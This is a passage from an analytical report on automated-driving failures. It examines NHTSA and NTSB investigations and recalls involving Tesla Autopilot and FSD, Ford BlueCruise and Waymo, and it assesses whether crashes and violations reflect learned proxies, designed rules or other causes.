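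The driver had complained before the crash that the car steered towards that barrier. Worn paint there explains the repeated error as well as a map error does, although an error that recurs in one place usually suggests a problem with the map. Repainting the line and driving past again would have been an easy grade 4 test.

### Stopped emergency vehicles

NHTSA opened its largest Autopilot investigation in August 2021 because Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at earlier crashes. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22-002), the more detailed stage of a defect investigation. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes.

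| How NHTSA sorted them | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla's front hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Not enough information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully in use, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
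| Other | 37 | 0 |

The top three rows add up to the 467 crashes in NHTSA's findings. Only the 211 frontal collisions are much use in a search for proxies, because in the other two groups the car lost grip or the driver took over the steering.

Crashes into emergency vehicles look like a promising cluster to search for learned proxies. A network might have trouble recognizing a fire truck that is parked at an angle or whose flashing lights obscure its outline. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark, so Tesla was working on the problem.

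All 16 of the crashes that NHTSA studied closely were on controlled-access highways, where emergency and maintenance crews are among the few people who routinely stop in a live lane. A system that was bad at detecting stationary vehicles of any kind would therefore hit many fire trucks. To tell whether Tesla's system had a specific problem with emergency vehicles or a general one with stationary vehicles, a researcher would need to know how often Teslas passed or hit ordinary cars stopped in the same kinds of places.

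Some part of the car usually detected the obstacle. Forward collision warnings came on just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. These functions are separate from Autopilot and may use different rules, but their activation makes a complete sensing failure unlikely in those cases. The cluster is grade 2, and its trained part is "unknown".

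NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, attributes the crashes to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and how much of the driving it took over, but does not identify a cue. The evidence for the mismatch is good. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could determine when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. In 59 of those, the driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

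### Steering torque as a stand-in for attention

For years Autopilot monitored drivers' attention mainly by measuring torque, the twisting force their hands applied to the steering wheel. Tesla's engineers chose this measure, so it is a designed proxy.

The sensor responds to the difference between the two hands. If the left and right hands pull down on the rim with forces F_L and F_R, and the wheel has radius r, the torque is

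τ = r × (F_L − F_R)

If an attentive driver rests both hands on a steering wheel with a radius of 0.18 metres, each with a force of 3 newtons, the two torques cancel and the car will eventually prompt the driver to hold the wheel. A sleeping driver with one hand hooked over the rim, pulling with the same 3 newtons, produces a torque of 0.54 newton-metres, and a 300-gram weight hanging from the rim produces about the same.

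In 2021, Consumer Reports' engineers hung a small weighted chain on the steering wheel of a Model Y on a test track, and Autopilot kept driving with nobody in the driver's seat. Without torque on the wheel, Autopilot normally gives warnings and then slows down. The driver's attention was absent either way, but the car's behavior changed with the torque. This is grade 4 evidence for torque as a proxy for attention, and the "trained" entry is "no".

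The emergency vehicle crashes show the same weakness on public roads. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had detected hands on the wheel before the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for eight seconds on average. Only two of the 11 drivers had received an attention alert in the five minutes before the crash. NHTSA concluded that drivers could comply with Tesla's checks as designed and still crash.

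These figures don't show how often steering torque is a misleading sign of attention, because attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel mostly avoided crashing and so aren't in the sample. NHTSA also found that the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before 37 of 43 crashes of various kinds, but some of those drivers may have grabbed it only moments earlier.

The software also took torque on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver wanted to take over. Above a certain threshold, it switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control on. A driver reaching for something could nudge the wheel, lose lane-keeping and not notice. NHTSA studied in detail 55 crashes that followed an override, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of it. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it automatically. Autopilot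 resisted the driver and then switched Autosteer off, which may have discouraged people from steering at all.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers find a better way than steering-wheel torque to sense drivers' attention. Six years later, in July 2023, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about a configuration that weakened the torque checks by letting drivers go for extended periods without any prompt, Teslarati reported.

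### Did the Autopilot recall work?

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023 for about two million cars. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy added warnings, more checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or near traffic lights, and suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

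NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, on the day it closed the original investigation. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), part of the remedy was optional and drivers could easily reverse it, and the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Those crashes happened over about four and a half months, a slower pace than the 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the previous year of data. But not every car had the remedy at first, and NHTSA gave no mileage, so the count doesn't show whether the remedy worked.

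NHTSA's own tests are more informative. Its testers covered the driver-facing camera and could not find any difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the remedy, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Without the camera, the car presumably had to rely on steering-wheel torque, and this designed proxy for attention had not changed.

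NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the remedy by January 2026, so missing installations can no longer explain many crashes. NHTSA has not announced a result for the query.

### Braking for nothing

In February 2022 NHTSA opened investigation PE22-002 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that Teslas had braked suddenly on highways for no visible reason. The investigation covered about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and many people suspected the camera-only system because of the timing.

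A neural network that processes camera images could well make a car brake for a misleading cue such as the shadow of an overpass. The shadow moves during the day, so if the car brakes there only at certain hours, the shadow is a better explanation than the map. But owners' complaints seldom include the time, the exact place and what the car displayed.

Sudden braking alone is weak evidence of a proxy, because a communication fault can also cause it. Tesla had already recalled nearly 12,000 cars with FSD Beta in October 2021 after false collision warnings and emergency braking. Two onboard chips had lost communication, which made the video networks run inconsistently and calculate the wrong velocity for other vehicles. To the driver this would have felt like braking for a shadow, though the networks had not learned anything wrong. The fault affected a different and much smaller group of cars,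 so it doesn't explain the 354 complaints.

There are many complaints, but "on a highway with cruise control on" is not a very distinctive context. PE22-002 is still a grade 1 case, and the trained part is "unknown". NHTSA has not published a cause.

### Ford BlueCruise and stationary vehicles

A manufacturer can reduce false braking by making the system less likely to react, and Ford did this with a hand-written rule. Its BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road.

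On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E killed two people beside stopped cars on a highway in Philadelphia. Both crashes happened at night, at around 70 miles per hour. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence.

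In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars. Ford had explained that BlueCruise's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary objects at 62 miles per hour and above, so that the car doesn't brake for objects outside its path.

The trade-off is real. At 62 miles per hour (27.7 metres per second), a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs

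27.7² / (2 × 3) ≈ 128 metres

to stop. At that distance it is hard to tell whether a stationary object is in the car's lane or beside it, especially on a curve. Still, the rule leaves the driver, and whatever emergency braking can do late on, as the only protection against a dark car in the road.

The case is grade 3, and the "trained" entry for the speed rule is "no". Poor detection in the dark could also have contributed, and the detection may be trained. The NTSB found that Ford's cars don't send crash data to the company, so other crashes may have gone unreported.

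### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies only on cameras, so low sun or fog can keep it from detecting a vehicle ahead. Tesla therefore added a second piece of software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA opened investigation PE24-031 in October 2024 after four crashes in which that software seemed to have failed. By March 18, 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26-002, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars.

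In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A sensing limit is the simplest explanation for these detection failures. The late or missing warnings are a better place to look for a proxy, because the image itself contained evidence that it was poor.

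This detector appears to be trained, since NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla about the training data for two versions of it, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The request covers the size of the training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and ten random training examples of every condition that triggers a warning.

The detector might, for instance, have learned to estimate visibility from how sharp the nearby lane markings look. In most weather, that is a reasonable guide to how far the cameras can see. But when there is a bank of fog or dust further ahead, the nearby markings still look sharp while the car in front disappears from view.

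The choice of cutoff could also explain missed warnings. A detector of this kind produces a score, and someone at Tesla chooses the score at which the driver gets a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 minutes in every million have dangerously poor visibility. A low cutoff might catch 180 of them and give false warnings in 5,000 other minutes, while a higher one might catch 120 and give false warnings in only 500. Drivers would much prefer the higher cutoff, but it would miss 60 more minutes of dangerously poor visibility.

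NHTSA has asked for the figures that could distinguish between these explanations: the cutoffs, the counts of correct and missed detections, and every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections. If the cutoff is too high, lowering it should recover most of the misses. If the detector relies on a poor cue, it will rate some foggy scenes as clear with high confidence, and no reasonable cutoff will catch them.

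Tesla told NHTSA that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla began work on that update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It also announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates performance loss in glare. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether statements like this one are accurate.

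The agency is also interested in an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. It also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. That change concerns the driver rather than the system's detection, since a correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

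Tesla's answers on the training data were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight other questions, including those on the crashes themselves and on "Radar Saves Us". The public may not get to read the important parts of these answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that an earlier Tesla response is entirely confidential.

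By late 2026, NHTSA had announced no outcome and had described the failure in glare and dust only as a concern. The case is therefore grade 2, with a "yes" for the trained part. A formal finding on those conditions would raise it to grade 3.

### Red lights and rail crossings

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another FSD investigation, PE25-012, into cars that broke traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved running a red light or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic.

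In six crash reports, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. In at least some of the incidents, the car had stopped completely first. A car that stops has usually detected the red light or the traffic waiting at it, so something later probably prompted it to go. That could have been a green arrow for the next lane or the movement of a neighboring car, since both often coincide with a green light for the car's own lane.

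Some owners complained that the screen showed the wrong signal color. In a modular system, a wrong color would place the error in perception, while a correct red would point to planning. In Tesla's end-to-end network, the screen image and the car's path may be separate outputs, so the screen is a less reliable guide to why the car moved.

Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The United States has roughly 300,000 intersections with traffic lights. If NHTSA's 25 red-light reports fell on them at random, the chance of any two landing on the same one would be about

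(25 × 24 / 2) / 300,000 = 0.1%

Busy intersections and drivers who pass the same lights every day make a coincidence more likely than that, but the layout in Joppa probably contributed. NHTSA says Tesla has since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection". A repair to one location suggests a map error or a local rule, although Tesla could also have trained the network on more recordings from Joppa. If the signals there are unusually placed, anyone looking for a cue could start with photographs of the intersection.

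The same investigation covers rail crossings. Senator Markey's office cites an NBC News report of at least six owners whose cars crashed or nearly crashed at or near train tracks with FSD on, with video in several cases. Some of the cars drove past warning signs or failed to respond to active gates. Crossings may be too rare in the training data for the network to have learned to handle them, in which case the failures would not be due to a learned proxy. The videos could suggest a proxy if they show FSD handling some crossings well and failing at others that lack a particular feature.

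Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, but it released an FSD update the same week, according to Carrier Management (2025). CKOM reports that Tesla has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Many drivers in these incidents told regulators that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. When a car has stopped correctly at a red light, the driver supervising it has little reason to expect it to pull out, and may have only a second or two to brake if it does.

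The red-light and rail-crossing cases are both grade 2, though the evidence for the rail crossings is much weaker. NHTSA is investigating the end-to-end versions of FSD together with older ones. The "trained" entry is "yes" for the end-to-end versions and "unknown" for the older ones. Complaints had risen to 62 by December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its questions. The answers were due in January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that Tesla was still getting more time for some of them in March. NHTSA has not announced any findings.

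## Using a repair as a test: school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones

When a company names a cause and repairs it, the following months are a rough test of its explanation. The explanation becomes more credible if the failures stop, but if they continue, either the named cause was incomplete or the repair didn't work. Waymo filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 that outsiders can examine this way. The school bus recall is the most useful, because a school district in Texas had cameras on every bus and kept counting failures after the repair.

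### How much a quiet period proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's confidence in the named cause:

odds after = odds before × P(result | cause is right) / P(result | cause is wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the explanation is correct and the repair is sound, the system has a 90% chance of going three months without a failure. If the explanation is wrong, the chance is still 30%, because the failure is rare. Three months without a failure then triples the odds that the explanation is right, and a new failure divides them by seven. But if the failure involves school buses and the three months are June, July and August, when few school buses run, both chances are close to 100%, and the absence of a failure barely changes the odds.

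Exposure is how often the cars encounter a situation in which they can fail. The school calendar affects exposure to school buses, rain affects exposure to flooded roads, and construction schedules affect exposure to work zones. Fleet growth also affects exposure, as it did for the gates and chains.

Publicity can change the number of incidents counted even if the driving stays the same. The school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed its bus footage only after news of an incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing. A count based on drivers' reports would have shown no problem before the news and might have shown a sudden problem afterwards.

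Companies also tend to make several changes at once, as Waymo did after the utility pole crash. A release takes days or weeks to reach every car, so a failure during that time may involve either version of the software.

Finally, a repair can stop a failure and leave its cause in place, as Avride's limits on lane changes may have done.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and away along the bus's left side. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open investigation PE25013 on October 17.

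Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the path, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

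The feature for priority vehicles existed before the failure. Waymo wrote that the behavior appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then went on. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date but may be a separate event, because Waymo found its event through its own monitoring and doesn't describe the car as stopping.

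This is a grade 3 account because Waymo identified what the car was responding to. The car followed a prediction of what another vehicle would do when it should have followed the bus's lights and stop arm. Engineers designed the feature that gives way to priority vehicles, so a learned proxy is more likely in the predictor. For example, a city bus usually pulls out within seconds of stopping, and a predictor trained mainly on city buses might predict that a school bus will do the same. Waymo did not disclose whether the part it changed in August was trained, so that entry is "unknown".

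After Waymo's software update, the system no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. Waymo did not mention correcting the prediction, so the predictor may still predict that the car is blocking the bus, without this affecting the driving. Even a perfect record after the update therefore wouldn't show that a learned proxy, if there was one, had gone.

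### Did the November update work?

Waymo installed the update in stages between November 5 and November 17, 2025. On November 5 it also wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to say that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied two weeks later in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). They counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

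Those five passes may not show that the update failed, because any of the cars could have been running the old software. Cameras recorded all 19 passes, including these five, between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The last of Waymo's cars received the update on November 17. Waymo's letter may have been misleading about the timing, but that wouldn't tell us whether the update worked.

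The 19 passes suggest that Waymo's explanation was incomplete even before the repair. Waymo linked only 12 citations, all from September 25 to November 14, to the behavior in the recall. If all 12 were from Austin, seven of the district's 19 passes had some other cause, and the number is higher if some of the 12 were from Atlanta. The earliest of the 20 passes reported by FOX 7 Austin was in the first week of classes, about a month before the August release reached most of the fleet.

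The videos also show behavior that the recall doesn't cover. Waymo described cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then went again. But in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some cars didn't stop at all, and he compared the others to drivers at a stop sign. That comparison suggests another possible cue, since a school bus's stop arm carries a small stop sign. A car that treated it as an ordinary stop sign would pause and go, whether or not it predicted that another vehicle was trying to get past. Nobody has published a test of this idea, but it would be easy to run one in simulation by removing the sign and leaving the bus and its lights unchanged.

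Austin is a good place to look for the effect of the update because two of the usual confounders are weak there. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, so publicity should have had little effect on how many passes it could find. Waymo also kept driving during school hours, although the district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. In an email on November 24, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause would have protected students, but it would also have made the later count almost useless for testing the software.

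Ekbatani reports 24 passes by mid-January 2026, the latest on January 12. The NTSB lists another on January 14. In early March the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo since August. The table is based on the assumption that those tickets were for these 25 passes. School days in the table are weekdays minus an estimate of the holidays.

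| Period | Passes | School days (estimated) | Passes per five school days |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | 62 | 1.5 |
| November 17, 2025 to January 14, 2026 | 6 | 27 | 1.1 |
| January 15 to March 6, 2026 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The second row allows a rough comparison of two possibilities. If the update did nothing, the old rate would have produced about eight passes in 27 school days. If it removed every pass of the kind Waymo described, and seven of the original 19 had other causes, about three would have remained. The actual number was six. Under the Poisson model used earlier for the gates and chains, a count of six is about twice as likely if the update did nothing. This is only weak evidence that the update failed, and the count is also compatible with a repair that partly worked.

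The third row shows a much larger change. At the original rate, the cameras would have recorded about 11 passes between mid-January and early March, and the chance of recording none would have been well below one in a thousand. Something probably improved in January, two months after the update that was supposed to fix the problem. Waymo filed the recall on December 10, too early for the filing to include an explanation of the improvement.

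These figures could be wrong by one or two. Education Week (2026) attributes the NTSB's January 23 decision to investigate to 23 incidents, which is fewer than the district had reported the week before. Some passes may also not have been ticketed. The drop would still be large with one or two more passes in the last period.

Waymo also appears to have been working on how its cars detect school bus signals, as well as on the cars' priorities. In early December it brought two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour test with seven school buses from different manufacturers. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo called this "a collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Recordings of light patterns would be of little use for fixing a badly ranked rule, but Waymo would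 need them to retrain or test the part of perception that decides whether a bus's signals are on. Hafezizadeh said two or three more passes followed the test, but new recordings take time to affect the software on the road.

Waymo's 25 tickets are a tiny share of the illegal passes in Austin, where the cameras now catch a little over 7,000 a year by all drivers. We can't infer much from that about who drives better around buses, because human drivers meet far more of them. Pickford objected that the Waymo cars "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Waymo paid every ticket on time, but to change how the fleet drives, engineers have to change the software that all the cars share.

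### What NHTSA's later count shows

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. That is nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

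This sounds like proof that the repair failed, but a majority of incidents is not a rate. If E₁ and E₂ are the exposure before and after the repair, and r is the new failure rate divided by the old one, most incidents will come after the repair whenever

r > E₁ / E₂

The August software was in wide use for about 45 school days before the update was complete, and roughly 180 more passed before NHTSA opened the query. Suppose the update cut the failure rate by two thirds, from 0.6 incidents per school day across the country to 0.2. The fleet would have had 27 incidents before the update and 36 after it, so 57% of the incidents would have come after the update despite the improvement.

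However, NHTSA may have counted from a much earlier date. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every relevant incident in the three years before December 3, 2025. If the count goes back that far, E₁ is larger, and a majority of incidents after the repair is a worse sign.

The public can't settle this because the totals are confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that the only visible number is eight citations from the Austin district. That doesn't match the 19 violations Reuters attributes to the district, or the 25 tickets. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's count may therefore come from Waymo's own monitoring. If Waymo searched its logs more thoroughly once regulators were asking, better detection could explain part of the later majority.

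Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is true, it is good evidence that the cars got better. At the rate of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have issued about 30 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, leaving out the summer. The claim is also consistent with the empty last row of the table. However, it covers only citations, and a car that passes a bus without a camera will rarely be cited.

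Waymo's statement and NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the repair are stronger evidence against the November update together than either is alone. If the incidents largely ended in March, most of those after the repair happened in the first 75 or so school days. For them to outnumber the incidents in the 45 days before the repair, the new rate would have to be at least 60% of the old one. If incidents instead continued after March without citations, Waymo's statement would be less reassuring.

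NHTSA has asked Waymo for the information that would resolve most of this. The request covers the number of times each car has met a stopped school bus, which is the right measure of exposure, the software version in every incident, and the date and reason for every related design change since March 2020. With this, an analyst could calculate a failure rate for each version and see which design change changed that rate. Waymo's answers were due on January 20, 2026.

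### A wrong answer from a remote agent

International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), which covers the recall query, opens with a car passing a school bus in Austin on January 12, one of the incidents after the update. That incident is a poor example of the update failing, because the car moved off after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

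According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus was loading students at about 7:55 a.m., in clear and dry weather, on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were strobing and its two stop arms were extended. The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed in the lane beside the bus, and another passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. After that, the agent in Novi, Michigan, answered, and the Waymo car passed the bus, followed by the human driver behind it.

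The January 12 incident looks the same from outside as the failure in the recall, because in both a Waymo car stops for a school bus and then drives past it. But in the recall the software decided that the car was blocking someone, while on January 12 the car acted on wrong information from a human agent. Anyone searching for learned proxies who counted both as one failure would attribute a human mistake to a network. They would also expect too much of the repair, because changing the car's priorities can't correct an agent's answer.

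The agent's answer was, by design, a proxy for the state of the bus's signals. Waymo could check this by replaying the scene with the answer "Yes". If the car stayed where it was, the answer controlled its behavior rather than the real signals. The answer conflicted with the lights and stop arms in front of the car, and the car could have rejected it but did not.

The agent's error doesn't explain why the car needed the agent's input. It was daylight, the signals were on, and the car had already stopped, so the system had some evidence of a school bus but apparently not enough to identify the signals with confidence. Perhaps the network that reads bus signals was less confident about strobing lights than about the more familiar slow flash. If so, the light patterns Waymo recorded in December would help. This part of the system is almost certainly trained. A proper test would show it the same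 bus with each type of light in turn.

Remote assistance may account for other passes too. NHTSA asked Waymo when an agent may let a car pass a stopped school bus, and requested video of the agent's involvement in each incident. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published a count of the incidents that involved an agent. The NTSB is examining the January 12 pass together with the other Austin incidents, and according to Bot Mutiny that investigation was still open in November 2026. The January 12 pass is therefore a grade 3 case of a rival explanation, and the later incidents in NHTSA's query are grade 2, with their causes unknown.

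### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect: its cars may slow but not stop for such water on "higher speed roadways". The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles.

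The car detected the hazard, so a complete failure of perception is unlikely. The wording also implies that the car would stop for the same water on a slower street. That could be reasonable engineering, because the water's depth is uncertain and a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind.

Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, F the cost of driving into deep water, and S the cost of stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. Stopping is the better choice if

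p > S / (S + F)

Suppose F is 10, and S is 1 on a quiet street but 5 on a fast road. The car should stop on the street if p is above 9%, but on the fast road only if p is above 33%. If it estimates p at 20%, it will stop on the street but continue on the fast road. Engineers could have written such a rule by hand and chosen values that made the car continue too often.

A trained planner could also have learned to respond this way. People seldom stop in the lane of a fast road, so recordings of human driving would teach a network that cars keep moving there. Road type would then be a context-bound cue that misleads the planner when the road is flooded. To test for this, Waymo would have to simulate the same water on roads with different speed limits, with the car approaching at the same speed each time. Otherwise, a difference in the car's response might only reflect the longer distance a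 faster car needs to stop.

The case is grade 3 because Waymo set out the conditions for failure, though it did so after describing a single event. It is "unknown" whether the failing part was trained.

Waymo's first remedy can't decide between these explanations. On the day of the event, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This sensibly reduced the cars' exposure to floods but didn't change how they responded to water. If no Waymo car entered a flood in the following months, the restrictions or dry weather alone could explain it. On May 11, NHTSA wrote in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the full remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. That remedy could test an explanation of the failure only if the cars returned to the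 roads that Waymo had closed to them.

The flood recall has no useful "before" period either. Waymo attributed the school bus failure to a particular release, so that failure had a starting date. The flood recall goes back to March 17, 2022, the same general start date as in the pickup and utility pole recalls. The cars may have responded to floods this way for four years without encountering a flood like the one that led to the recall.

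### Freeway work zones

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. The July 2 version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists these events:

| Date | Place | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
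| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into a closed lane beside their own |

Like the chain collisions, these events aren't independent, and several cars may have met the same closure within a few hours. It is safer to treat them as three days on which the system met a kind of closure it couldn't handle. Both April dates fell on a weekend, when crews often close freeways, so a weekly count of failures would partly reflect the construction schedule.

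After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. By May 18 its cars were on Bay Area freeways, and seven entered a work zone in one day. The April measures may have failed, or they may have solved a different problem. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize ramp signs for closures that road agencies had planned. In the Bay Area, they were already on the freeway and went through a gap in a line of cones. A fair test of the April measures would need results from closed ramps in Phoenix after the cars returned.

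Waymo said the May events happened because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the work zone, or both. If a car recognized the zone and went in to avoid something else, the fault was in planning and would resemble the school bus failure, where a generally sensible aim overrode a more important one. If the car didn't recognize the zone, the fault was in perception. A network might then have treated the gap between two cones as an opening, as one might have done with the chained parking lot entrances. Waymo did not say which reason applied to which car, so the case is grade 2 and its trained part is "unknown".

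The evidence that road type changed the response is also weaker here than in the flood case. Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street, so a planner might drive into a coned lane on a freeway but not on a city street. Waymo limited the recall to cars that can drive on freeways, but it didn't describe how those cars handle similar cones on city streets, so the limit may show only where Waymo found the problem.

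Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, describes those restrictions as the interim remedy. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started to return to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. A lack of freeway work-zone incidents during the five weeks of restrictions would not show that the repair works. The test of the repair starts on June 25 at the earliest, and its results become stronger evidence only as the cars encounter more work zones.

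A good result would still leave the cause uncertain because Waymo changed several things at once. The new software recognizes work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, slows the car when it may be inside one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote agents more ability to help a car that has entered a zone. The first two changes correspond to Waymo's two explanations. Waymo could have tested which was right by installing each change in a different group of cars, or by replaying the May 18 recordings with one change at a time. The original June 17 report in the NHTSA file mentions only general "software improvements" and "operational protocols", so it is worth checking for an amended filing before grading a case.

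Outsiders would also have trouble noticing if the work-zone repair failed. In Austin, the school district had its own cameras and reason to count violations. No comparable record exists for freeway work zones, and a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't trigger a federal crash report. If cars did this again, the public would probably learn of it from a road worker's video or another Waymo recall.

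## What the records cannot show, and what would

The strongest cases so far are mostly grade 3, because a company or an investigator named the cue but nobody changed it to see how the system would respond. Redaction is part of the reason, but other limits would remain even if NHTSA published every report in full.

### A proxy that works leaves no record

A learned proxy causes an error only when the cue and the target come apart, and companies report the error only if the result is serious enough. Let N be the number of times a fleet meets a situation, q the share of those encounters in which cue and target disagree, and h the share of disagreements that lead to a report. The expected number of reports is

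N × q × h

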